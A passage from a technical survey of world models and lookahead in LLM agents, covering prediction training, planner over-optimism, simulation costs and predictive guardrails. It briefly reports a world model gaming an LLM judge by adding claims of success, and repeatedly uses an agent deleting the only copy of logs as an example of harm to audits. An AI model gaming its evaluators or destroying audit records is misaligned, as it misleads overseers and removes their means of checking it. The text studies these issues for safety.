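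Ko and colleagues got better results by staying in one narrow field. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the outputs of about 497,000 programs. It correctly predicted the printed output of 77.9% of new programs, nearly twice the rate of the best prompted model. For 86.4%, it correctly predicted the type of error or that there would be none. However, the new programs came from the same 17 tasks as the training programs. The result shows that the model can predict new actions in familiar environments, which many companies would need, but gives little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

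### What the records leave out

A trained model is most reliable for the kinds of action in its training data. Ko and colleagues kept programs that crashed, because a model trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where its predictions matter most to the search. Gu and colleagues removed failed interactions, pages that blocked automated visitors and potentially harmful data. For environments with a graphical interface, the Qwen team removed runs disrupted by network errors or by tests that check whether the visitor is human. This filtering makes the data cleaner, but a model trained on few failed actions may rarely predict failure.

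In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models as world models for five text environments. They found that the benefit to agents depended on how much of the possible behaviour the training records covered and how complex the environment was. Records of careful administrators, for instance, would contain few examples of someone deleting the only copy of a log, so a model trained on them would have to extrapolate the consequences from other kinds of deletion.

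Training also cannot supply a fact that is missing from the input. The Qwen team found that its simulator was useful for training agents only when its description of the starting state was detailed enough. In one test with tool-using agents, practising in a poorly specified simulation lowered the success rate from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the instructions described the environment's hidden state and how the simulator should respond, practice raised the rate to 36.1%. For the full server, the developer would need to tell the world model about the backups or let the agent look for them first.

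### Teaching the agent to predict

The same model can both predict and act. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes RWML, a way to train an agent on the results of its own actions. The agent first attempts some tasks, which produces a record of transitions. It then practises predicting the next state from the history and the action, reasoning in writing before it answers.

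The difficulty is deciding whether a prediction is good enough. In ALFWorld, the real result of going to a side table might be "You see a mug, a pepper shaker, and a tomato". A prediction that lists the same objects in another order is just as useful, but ordinary language-model training penalises it for every word that differs. RWML instead uses an embedding model $E$, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The reward compares the predicted state $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ with the real one:

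$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{s}_{t+1}),\, E(s_{t+1})\big) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a prediction earns the reward if it is within a distance $\tau$ of what happened. Nobody has to label the answers or say whether the agent completed its task. The method's developers call this a sim-to-real reward because it measures the gap between simulation and reality.

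RWML was tested on ALFWorld and on $\tau^2$-Bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests. The figures are the percentages of tasks the agent solved.

| Training | ALFWorld | $\tau^2$-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Predicting the exact words of the next state | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reward for completing tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| RWML, then reward for completing tasks | 87.9 | 43.7 |

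Learning to predict improved the agent's actions even though the training never rewarded it for completing tasks. On $\tau^2$-Bench, the share of invalid tool calls, such as calls to tools that don't exist, fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. A model trained on the same data but rewarded only for using the correct format solved 15.1% of the ALFWorld tasks, so most of RWML's gain came from learning what actions do. Rewards for completing tasks were far more effective on ALFWorld.

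Xu and colleagues, who work at some of the same institutions as the original team, retrained the ALFWorld agents and got similar results for RWML. Their results for exact-word training differed more. After further training with a reward for completing tasks, their agent solved 60.8% of the tasks, compared with 80.4% in the original experiments. Exact-word training seems to be a poor choice in this setting, but how much it lowers performance is uncertain.

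A prediction could earn the full sim-to-real reward while getting the most important fact wrong. "The logs have a backup" and "the logs have no backup" are similar sentences, and an embedding model may place them close together.

LLM judges can assess such sentences more carefully, but models can learn to write whatever the judges rate highly. The Qwen team found that its world model was adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions, which earned higher ratings. To prevent this, the team based part of the reward on automatic checks and required exact matches where possible. In RWML, the agent's success on ALFWorld fell from 32.6% to 3.6% when an LLM judge that gave partial credit replaced the embedding comparison. A world model that learns to add claims of success could especially mislead a planner searching for an action that will succeed.

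### The mail-server example

The Qwen team also tested whether prediction training helps an agent act. It trained a 35-billion-parameter model only to predict the results of single actions, then gave it full tasks with tools. The model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%.

One of these tasks was to set up a mailing list using Postfix, which receives and delivers email, and Mailman, which manages the list. Both before and after training, the model ran into an error in which Postfix rejected the list's address as an unknown user. The untrained model predicted that Postfix would choose a route before checking the recipient, so it would only need to tell Postfix where to send the list's mail. It tried several routing settings and ran out of time.

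The trained model predicted that Postfix would check the recipient first, so mail for an unknown address would never reach the routing step. It added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients and passed all the tests. The prediction saved the agent from trying settings that could not have worked.

To see whether this was part of a pattern, the Qwen team looked for turns where the agent's written reasoning included an explicit prediction. It counted a prediction as correct if its meaning matched what the environment then returned. Accuracy rose from 69.9% before training to 78.3% afterwards. These figures leave out turns without an explicit prediction, which may have been harder. Better predictions also may not have caused the higher success rate, since the same training could have improved the model's general knowledge of terminals.

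The mail-server example concerns a general fact about Postfix, which the model could have learned from documentation or other servers. The result does not suggest that an agent could learn from training whether a particular server has a backup.

Agents can also learn to write convincing forecasts without learning to predict well. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, found this in agents trained late in their development on examples of looking ahead, and call it the format-capability gap. To remedy it, they start earlier in development, annotating a large collection of agent runs with summaries of what actually happened next and training the model to produce those summaries in advance.

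Later in training, the agent also states its probability $q$ of completing the task. If $I$ is 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, the reward for this estimate is

$$I - (q - I)^2.$$

An agent that fails after giving itself a 90% chance gets −0.81, while one that fails after giving itself a 20% chance gets −0.04. Over many attempts, the agent does best by reporting its true chance of success. Zhang and colleagues report that a model with 2 billion parameters did better on search and mathematics when trained this way than with other training methods. An agent can estimate its chance of success accurately without predicting what it might damage along the way.

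### What a capable agent must already know

An agent can also learn to predict without anyone training it to. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove, under four assumptions, that an agent must learn to predict if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities don't change, and the agent sees the full state.
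- The agent can get from any state to any other state by some sequence of actions.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. It accepts goals that consist of up to $n$ subgoals in order, including choices between two such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. By watching which choices the agent makes for different goals, an observer can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

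$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof recovers probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose an action succeeds 70% of the time, and we ask the agent to try it 100 times. Before it starts, it must choose between two goals, "at most $k$ successes" and "more than $k$ successes". A competent agent picks "more than" when $k$ is 50 and "at most" when $k$ is 90. The value of $k$ at which it switches, around 70, reveals the probability. We don't have to look inside the agent or ask it to predict anything.

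The bound tightens slowly as the agent becomes more capable. With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it guarantees an estimate within 25 percentage points for goals with 10 subgoals and within 7.5 points for goals with 100. It is much less informative about rare events. If an action has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the estimate from the same agent with 100 subgoals could be off by 1.5 points. That is more than the risk itself, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions without representing the danger at all.

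The second assumption also rules out irreversible actions, because an agent that can reach any state from any other can always undo what it did. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee about irreversible actions such as deleting the only copy of the logs, whose consequences matter most for oversight. The assumption about success is hard to check on a real server, where nobody knows the best possible chance of achieving each goal.

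*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the other restrictions by extending the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. The extension to random agents holds if $\delta$ is below one half, and the estimates for them are less accurate. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

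By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is good only at single-step goals need not reveal any useful information about the probabilities. The difference depends on how far ahead the agent's goals reach. An LLM in a ReAct loop chooses one action at a time, but it may still be good at goals that take many steps.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain information about its environment, but not that the agent consults this information in the form of predictions. For evidence of that, Richens and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Thomas Bush and others of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The agent learned by trial and error and wasn't designed with a world model. Bush and colleagues could nevertheless read planned routes for the boxes from the activity inside its neural network. When they altered that activity, the agent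 changed its route. This is strong evidence of planning in one small network, but it doesn't show how often LLM agents do the same.

"Reactive" and "planning" describe the design of an agent's loop. A reactive agent may predict consequences internally, and an agent that writes out its predictions may write useless ones. The distinction still matters in practice because software can record a written prediction and compare it with the result, while researchers have to infer a hidden prediction from the agent's choices or from activity inside the model.

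### Trying the action on a copy

An agent can run a command somewhere harmless instead of using a model to predict what it would do. Many tools offer a dry run for this purpose. The file-copying program rsync, for example, has a `--dry-run` option that lists the files it would copy without copying them. Developers can also run the real command on a test server or on a virtual machine restored from a recent snapshot.

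A copy of the system runs the actual command on real software. No one has to model how Postfix orders its checks, because Postfix itself performs them. The copy also includes facts about the particular system, as long as someone copied them. But the result is still a prediction about the live server, and it is wrong wherever the copy and the live server differ.

The more steps a dry run skips, the more problems it can miss. If the second disk is too small for the archive, an rsync dry run will still list all the files correctly, because the error occurs only when rsync tries to write them. Running the real transfer on a full copy of the server would reveal the problem, provided that the copy's second disk is the same size and equally full.

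Even a complete copy of the machine leaves out other people. The tools in $\tau^2$-Bench may behave exactly like real ones, but the customer's reactions still come from a prompted LLM, and the RWML experiments used a cheaper model for this role than the official version does. Similarly, a copy of the full server can show that deleting the logs brings the disk below 80 per cent, but not that the security team will ask for them two days later.

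Outside services cause a different problem. A test copy of an online shop must not charge real credit cards, so its developers replace the payment company with a stand-in that gives programmed answers. The agent then learns nothing about failures the developers didn't think of. If they connect the copy to the real payment company instead, the test can have real consequences.

Conditions on the live system may also differ from those in the test. Another program may fill the second disk between the test and the real move, and a command that works on a quiet test server may fail under normal load. The agent can reduce this risk by making the copy shortly before it acts and rechecking the important conditions on the live system, but some risk remains because the live system keeps changing.

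An agent can combine predictions with real runs. The model built by Ko and colleagues gives each prediction a confidence score, based on its certainty about whether the program will crash and with what error. The agent relies on the prediction when the score is high and runs the program when it is low. It also runs any program that seems to be the best so far, whatever the score. This saves hours of computation, and a wrong prediction does little harm because the programs run in a test environment. If a command could delete the only copy of something, low confidence would be a reason to run it on a copy of the system instead of the real one.

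### How errors build up over a rollout

A planner that looks several steps ahead has to predict each state from the one it predicted before. If each step has an independent 2% chance of error, the chance that a ten-step rollout goes wrong somewhere is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%.$$

Errors accumulate in a rollout as they do over a long run of real actions, but a rollout contains no new observations that could expose a mistake, so every later prediction builds on it.

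| Accuracy per step | Whole rollout correct after 3 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 78.3% | 48% | 29% | 9% |
| 69.9% | 34% | 17% | 3% |

The last two rows use the accuracies from the Terminal-Bench runs, before and after prediction training. These rows are only an illustration, since the agent made those predictions after reading the real results of its earlier actions. Models in *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s benchmark also predict one step at a time from a real history. Accuracy could fall faster in a rollout, where the model's earlier mistakes become part of its input. It could also fall more slowly, because some errors don't affect later steps.

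Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer at depths of one, two and three steps on live websites. It did better than the reactive agent at every depth, but its advantage shrank beyond the first step. This was mainly because the model tended to generate simulated actions that would help complete the task, even if the page it had just predicted had no button for them. As a result, all the rollouts began to look fairly successful, and the planner could no longer separate good first actions from bad ones.

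Replanning after every real observation keeps prediction errors from accumulating over the whole task. It helps less when an action's harm appears several steps later, because the agent must predict those steps correctly before it acts.

A prediction may hold up better if it covers less. Zhang and colleagues had their agent forecast a short summary of what lay ahead instead of every output, partly to avoid compounding errors. Some consequences also last longer than others. Ten steps after an agent deletes logs, its prediction of disk usage may be badly out of date because other programs have written new files. But if there was no backup, its prediction that the logs are gone will still be as accurate as it was after one step.

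## When looking ahead makes decisions worse

An agent that looks ahead sometimes makes worse decisions than one that simply acts. One reason is that world models' predictions contain errors, and a planner searching for the best predicted outcome tends to choose actions that those errors make look better than they are. Correct predictions can also lead to worse decisions if the agent misreads them or keeps simulating when it should act.

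### Why planners overrate the best-looking action

Suppose a planner compares $N$ candidate actions. Candidate $i$ has a true value $v_i$, but the planner sees only a prediction,

$$\hat v_i = v_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Each prediction is as likely to be too high as too low. However, the planner picks the candidate with the highest prediction, and a candidate is more likely to come out on top if its error is positive.

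The effect is easiest to see when all the candidates are equally good. The choice then depends entirely on the errors, and the planner picks the action with the largest one. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the winner's average error is $\sigma m_N$, where

$$m_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$.

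| Equally good candidates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overrating of the winner, in units of $\sigma$ | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

A planner overrates the candidate it picks by about 0.85 standard deviations of the prediction error when it chooses among three, and by about 1.5 when it chooses among ten.

When the candidates differ in true value, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true values are also normally distributed, with standard deviation $\tau$, the winner looks better than the average candidate by $m_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$. On average, only a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that lead is real. With $\sigma = \tau$, the best of ten looks $2.18\tau$ better than average but is actually $1.09\tau$ better, so comparing candidates still helps, but half as much as it appears to. If the errors are much larger than the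 real differences, the predicted gain keeps growing as the planner adds candidates while the real gain stays close to zero.

Overrating does more damage when some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose an agent has one familiar action with a true value of 1, which it predicts perfectly, and nine unfamiliar actions with a true value of 0, which it predicts with an error of $\sigma = 1$. The chance that at least one unfamiliar action looks better than the familiar one is $1 - \Phi(1)^9$, or about 79%. With only one unfamiliar action, the chance would be 16%, so searching more widely makes this agent more likely to choose badly.

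Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner picks actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. This can lead the planner to choose harmful actions even when the model flags most of them. Suppose there are ten destructive ways to free space on the full server, and the world model has a 70% chance of predicting the damage from each. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten looks safe is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. If that action also frees more space than the safe options, the planner will choose it. A detection rate measured on ordinary actions can therefore overstate how well a world model protects against the actions a planner selects.

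### Short rollouts, ensembles and pessimism

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this problem before LLM agents existed. An agent that practised inside a learned model of a simulated robot could find movements that earned high rewards in the model but failed in the simulator itself. In 2019 Michael Janner and colleagues proposed keeping these practice runs, called rollouts, short. Each one started from a state the agent had really visited and covered only a few predicted steps, sometimes just one. Errors then had less time to build up, and the agent had fewer chances to drift into situations missing from the model's training data. On a simulated hopping robot, the researchers found that success in the model closely tracked success in the simulator, so the agent hardly seemed to exploit the model's errors.

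Another remedy is an ensemble, a set of models that developers train separately on the same records. The models tend to agree where the records are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. A planner can use the disagreement as a warning by scoring each action pessimistically:

$$\mathrm{score}(a) = \bar v(a) - \kappa\, s(a).$$

Here $\bar v(a)$ is the average of the models' predictions, $s(a)$ is their standard deviation, and $\kappa$ sets how cautious the planner is. MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020 for learning from fixed records, used versions of this idea. MOPO subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, and MOReL treated poorly known situations as dead ends with a low reward.

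On the full server, suppose that nine of ten models wrongly predict that a backup exists and score deleting the logs at 0.96, while the tenth scores it at 0.38. All ten score moving the archive at 0.88. Deleting the logs has an average score of 0.90, so a planner that uses the average deletes them. With $\kappa = 1$, the pessimistic score for deletion is 0.73, so a planner that uses the pessimistic score moves the archive.

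This protection is weaker with language models. Ten predictions from one LLM all come from the same trained model, not an ensemble of separately trained ones, and even LLMs from different companies learn from much of the same text. All the predictions may therefore rest on the same false assumption that the server has a backup. Pessimism also steers the agent away from unfamiliar actions that would have worked well.

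### Plans that work only inside the model

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu et al., 2026) tests how well plans made inside an LLM work outside it. It uses the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. Players write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. A program called the rules engine computes the true result of any set of orders, so the experimenters could check each plan.

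They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on records of human games and prompted two GPT-6 models without further training. The agent was DipNet, an older program trained to imitate human players, and six more copies played its opponents. The agent succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres after ten phases as it did at the start. Playing directly in the engine, it succeeded in 65.0% of 500 games. The experimenters then had it play the same games inside each LLM, recorded its orders and replayed them in the engine.

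| World model | Other players' orders | Success inside the LLM | Success when replayed in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Hidden | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hidden | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna | Hidden | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Hidden | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Given | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Given | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Luna | Given | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Given | 41.0% | 41.4% |

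When the LLMs had to guess what the other players would do, plans were much more successful in every LLM's simulations than in the engine. For example, about half of the successes in Qwen3-1.7B's simulations did not occur in the engine. This overestimation largely disappeared when the LLMs received everyone's orders, although GPT-6-Luna then greatly underestimated success, partly because it often failed to produce a valid board.

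This result shows that a world model can be too optimistic, but it isn't a clear case of model exploitation, because DipNet played its usual move on each predicted board and did not search for moves that the LLM overrated. The comparison with 65.0% also overstates the harm to an agent that replans. In the engine, DipNet was given the true board before every move, while the replayed plans were fixed in advance and any order that was illegal on the true board had no effect.

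A second experiment let the agent search before each movement phase. The agent proposed up to ten sets of orders, the LLM predicted the board after each, and the agent played the set with the best prediction. When the LLM knew the other players' orders, the agent gained more supply centres as it considered more candidates, and a Qwen3-1.7B model trained on 320,000 examples was nearly as useful as the engine. When the orders were hidden, the same model gave the agent almost no benefit. As Ni and colleagues increased the number of candidates to 32, the predicted gain from the chosen orders kept growing, but the real gain did not. This matches the arithmetic above for cases where the errors are much larger than the real differences between candidates.

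Another test helps explain those errors. The experimenters changed the agent's orders in ways that made no difference to the next board, then asked each LLM to predict the result of both the original and the changed orders. With the other players' orders hidden, Qwen3-1.7B predicted a difference in 51.5% of these cases and Qwen3-8B in 59.6%. A planner using either model would often prefer one set of orders to another that led to the same board. The GPT-6 models often changed their predictions when given the same prompt several times. GPT-6-Sol was consistent for only 3 of 17 prompts, and GPT-6-Luna for 2. Averaging repeated predictions would reduce this random variation, but it can't correct a wrong assumption about the opponents.

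Larger models and longer game histories did little to narrow the gap in prediction accuracy between hidden and known orders. Asking Qwen3-8B to predict the other players' behaviour before predicting the board raised its share of perfect predictions only from 20.8% to 22.9%. Ni and colleagues recommend that planners consider a range of actions the other players might take instead of relying on a single guess.

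Diplomacy is an extreme case because the opponents' secret orders often decide what happens. The experiment also used fixed opponents, who did not learn or negotiate. But software agents share their environments with other programs too, and a world model that predicts only the effects of the agent's own commands will miss what those programs do.

An over-optimistic model can still be useful for training. A small policy trained on 1,000 successful real games succeeded in 47.5% of its test games. Adding 1,000 games that the LLM had simulated raised this to 53.5%, about as much as adding 1,000 more real games did. The test covered only 200 starting boards, so these differences are uncertain.

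### Giving agents a perfect simulator

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* tested whether wrong predictions are the only reason looking ahead can make decisions worse. The experiments gave agents a perfect world model, an exact copy of their environment in which to try out actions.

The experimenters tested nine models that read both text and images. The models had to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes, find their way around a building, control a robot arm and solve Sokoban puzzles by pushing boxes. Some mistakes were permanent, such as falling into a hole or pushing a box into a corner. Each model worked under three conditions: it wasn't told about the simulator, it had the option to use it, or it was told to simulate before every real action.

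| Model | Success without simulator | Simulator optional | Simulator forced | Episodes with any simulation when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 7% |
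| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 22% |

Optional access to the simulator helped only the two GPT-5 models, and by no more than 0.02. GPT-5's rise from 0.47 to 0.48 could easily be chance. Llama-4-Maverick, which used the simulator in nearly every episode, fell from 0.35 to 0.27. All nine agents did worse when forced to simulate than they did without the simulator.

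The averages obscure an encouraging result on the frozen lake, a task where one wrong move ends the game and looking ahead should help most. GPT-5's success rate there rose from 0.77 to 0.89 with optional access and to 0.91 with forced use. However, the task had few test episodes, and most of the other models didn't improve on it.

The forced condition may also have been unfair, because each episode allowed at most 15 turns and, in the study's pseudocode, a simulation uses up a turn just as a real action does. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* reports no meaningful difference in episode length between the conditions, but its own figures show GPT-5-mini's episodes growing from 7.2 turns without the simulator to 13.3 with forced use. On the navigation task, GPT-4o-mini's forced episodes averaged 14.7 turns, of which 13.9 were simulations. This left less than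 one turn on average for real movement, which helps explain why the model rarely reached its destination. The model was wrong to keep simulating, but a higher turn limit might have reduced the effect of that mistake.

The agents' instructions may also have weakened their trust in the simulator. The prompt for the frozen lake described the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", although the simulator was an exact copy of the game.

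### How the agents misused correct predictions

To find out why simulation helped or hurt, the experimenters examined 60 cases by hand and drew up eight categories of cause for each outcome. GPT-4o then labelled the remaining cases by comparing runs with and without the simulator. According to these labels, simulation helped mostly by improving the agents' plans and their understanding of the situation, and hurt mostly by leading them to repeat actions or keep replanning without making progress. The experimenters also describe agents that used a simulation to confirm their first guess. They suggest simulating several competing guesses instead.

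These explanations are plausible, but the labels are weak evidence for how often each problem occurs. GPT-4o agreed with people on the main cause in 81.67% of cases, but the experimenters tested this on the same 60 cases they had used to build the categories. A more basic problem is that the study counts simulation as helping or hurting whenever the outcome differs between the two conditions, even if the agent never used the simulator. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used it in one of about 300 navigation episodes, yet the outcome changed in 31%. Most of those changes must have come from the different prompt or from chance.

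A similar test used questions about images, with a video generator in place of the exact simulator. GPT-5 never used the generator, but by the same method the generator "helped" on 6.9% of the questions in one benchmark and "hurt" on 6.5%. Giving models the option to use the generator barely changed any model's average score. Replacing it with a better version made almost no difference either, which fits with how rarely most models used it.

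The study also found that agents made more simulation calls in episodes they failed. This doesn't show that extra calls cause failure, because an agent stuck on a hard problem has more reason to keep simulating. The comparison between conditions is stronger evidence, and Llama-4-Maverick's eight-point drop is too large to dismiss as chance.

Encouraging the agents to simulate more didn't solve the problem. A prompt that favoured the simulator hardly changed how often GPT-4o and GPT-5 used it. Training had slightly more effect. After learning from 531 successful runs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the simulator more often, and its success rate on the frozen lake task rose from 0.45 to 0.48, but its score on a set of image questions that the training did not cover fell from 0.54 to 0.53. The experimenters conclude that agents need training in when to simulate and how to use the results.

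Software could also take over some of this work. In these experiments, the agent had to decide what to simulate, and the results stayed in its context next to real observations. In WebDreamer's planning loop, the software instead simulates every candidate action, chooses one and discards the rest. An agent in such a loop can't spend all its turns simulating, and it is less likely to mistake a simulated event for a real one. Nobody has compared the two designs using the same exact simulator.

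The experimenters left out Gemini and Claude because of the cost, and newer models have since surpassed the ones they tested. These newer models may use a simulator much better. The study still shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee better decisions, so accurate forecasts given to an agent as safety warnings could also fail to improve its decisions.

### When a simulation is worth its cost

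Simulating before every action wastes time and can make an agent worse, while never simulating leaves it exposed to permanent mistakes. A simple calculation can show when a simulation is likely to pay for itself. It needs six quantities:

- $h$, the probability that the proposed action is harmful
- $q$, the probability that the simulation reveals the harm if there is any, also called its recall
- $D$, the loss if the harm occurs
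- $f$, the probability of a false alarm when the action is safe
- $F$, the cost of a false alarm, such as the time spent on a slower alternative
- $c$, the cost of running the simulation

If the agent acts without simulating, its expected loss is $hD$. If it simulates first and avoids every action that raises an alarm, its expected loss is

$$c + h(1-q)D + (1-h)fF.$$

The first term is the simulation itself, the second is the harm that it misses, and the third is the cost of false alarms. Simulating pays when this total is less than $hD$, which simplifies to

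$$D > \frac{c + (1-h)fF}{hq}.$$

Suppose that 1% of actions are harmful and the simulation catches 70% of them. It also raises a false alarm for 5% of safe actions, each costing 5 units, and a simulation costs 1 unit. The agent should then simulate only if the possible loss is greater than

$$\frac{1 + 0.99 \times 0.05 \times 5}{0.01 \times 0.7} = \frac{1.2475}{0.007} \approx 178.$$

The answer depends heavily on how likely harm is. The table changes one assumption at a time.

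| Assumption changed | Simulating pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 178 |
| Harm probability of 10% | 17.5 |
| Harm probability of 0.1% | 1,785 |
| Recall of 35% | 356 |
| False-alarm rate of 20% | 284 |
| Simulation costs nothing | 35 |

Even a simulation that takes no time or compute isn't worth running if a mistake would do little harm, because its false alarms still disrupt the agent's work. With the original numbers, only about 12% of alarms would be real. Avoiding the action after every alarm makes sense when a safe alternative takes little extra effort, but it wastes a lot of work if each alarm stops the whole task.

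In the earlier example, deleting the logs on the full server had a 60% chance of causing serious loss. With that chance and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls to 2.6 units, so almost any loss worth worrying about would justify a simulation.

The rule assumes that the agent acts on the warnings, but the experiments with the exact simulator give reason to doubt this. If the agent acts on only half of the correct warnings, the threshold doubles to 356. Simulating can also reduce the agent's chance of completing its task. Llama-4-Maverick's success rate fell by eight points while it made an average of 4.8 simulation calls per episode. If completing a task is worth 100 units and simulation caused the whole drop, each call reduced the expected value of the task by about 1.7 units, and the threshold rises from 178 to about 416.

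Model exploitation lowers the effective recall, because the planner tends to choose actions whose harm the model has missed. Developers should therefore measure recall on the actions the planner picks. The probability of harm is hard to estimate for rare disasters, so the rule is more useful for sorting broad types of action than for making precise decisions. Simulation may also help an agent find a better way to complete its task, which would lower the threshold.

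### Learning how far to look ahead

An agent must also decide how many steps to simulate. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses this number before each action, from zero up to a fixed maximum. It then imagines one future of that length, looks for problems in it and chooses a real action. Because it imagines only one future, it avoids the overrating that comes from picking the best of many, but it can still be misled if that future is wrong.

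One version of the method needs no training and simply asks the LLM how far to look. For the trained version, the developers first have to decide what the right depth would have been in recorded expert runs. They do this by checking how likely the agent would be to choose the expert's action $a^*$ after seeing $k$ simulated steps, then subtracting a penalty for each step:

$$\tilde K = \arg\max_k \left[\log p(a^* \mid s, \hat\tau^{(k)}) - \lambda_K k\right].$$

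Here $s$ is the current state, $\hat\tau^{(k)}$ is the simulated future and $\lambda_K$ is the penalty. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of choosing the expert's action without looking ahead, 60% after one simulated step and 66% after two. With a penalty of 0.2 per step, the three scores are −1.20, −0.71 and −0.82. The best depth is one, because the second step improves the agent's choice too little to offset the added penalty.

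The agent first learns to imitate these depths and the experts' actions. It then practises in the environment with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{env}} - \lambda_K K - \lambda_{\text{step}},$$

where $r_{\text{env}}$ is the reward for the task, $K$ is the depth it chose and $\lambda_{\text{step}}$ is a small charge for each turn.

With Qwen3-8B, the trained agent solved 88.6% of the tasks in ALFWorld, the household text game. An agent trained only to imitate experts solved 70.7%. The closest competitor, which learned to predict outcomes during training but did not simulate them before acting, solved 82.1%. With two other base models, the trained agent beat that competitor by only one to two points, so most of the benefit may come from learning how the environment works. Without the practice stage, the Qwen3-8B agent solved only 71.4%.

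Liu and colleagues report that an agent choosing its depth separately for each action also solved more tasks than fixed-depth agents, while processing less text. With a fixed depth, success on ALFWorld peaked at three steps and then declined, as the predictions became less accurate. The adaptive agent also beat agents that chose their depth at random, so the benefit didn't come just from varying it.

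Davide Paglieri and colleagues reported a related pattern in 2025 for agents that write plans in words. Planning before every action made the agents worse on long tasks, but never planning also limited them. The researchers then trained agents to decide when a new plan was worthwhile. The agents' plans listed intentions and did not have to predict outcomes, so the result supports selective planning more than simulation.

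Adaptive lookahead and the break-even rule both weigh the benefit of a simulation against the resources it uses, but they count different benefits. *Imagine-then-Plan* rewards task success and penalizes looking ahead, with no separate term for damage. Like Deng and colleagues' learned rule for when to plan, this reward gives the agent no reason to take extra care before an easy but destructive action, such as deleting the logs.

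Penalizing damage in the reward would help, provided the agent causes some damage while practicing in a test environment and the developers can measure it. A simpler safeguard is to have the software require a simulation before any action the agent can't undo, whatever planning depth the agent would have chosen.

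## Blocking actions because of predicted harm

Software that requires a simulation before a risky action can also act on the result, instead of leaving that to the agent. A predictive guardrail works this way, judging a proposed action by its predicted consequences before the agent executes it. If they look harmful, the guardrail blocks the action and usually prompts the agent to propose another.

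### Checking an action or checking what follows from it

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to set up a Python project. The requirements didn't mention a virtual environment, which would have given the project its own copy of Python, so the agent tried to change the computer's system-wide version. This would have got the project running but broken package managers and system services that depended on the old version. Repairing the damage could have required reinstalling the system.

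Most guardrails for agents are reactive, meaning that they judge whether an action looks safe in the present state. Changing the Python version looks like a routine upgrade that fixes the immediate problem, so a reactive guardrail would probably approve it. A predictive guardrail also considers what a world model $W$ says would follow:

$$\text{reactive: } g(s_t, a_t) \qquad\qquad \text{predictive: } g\big(s_t, a_t, W(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

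In Chen and colleagues' other example of delayed harm, an agent clears logs and makes later audits impossible, much like the agent on the full server.

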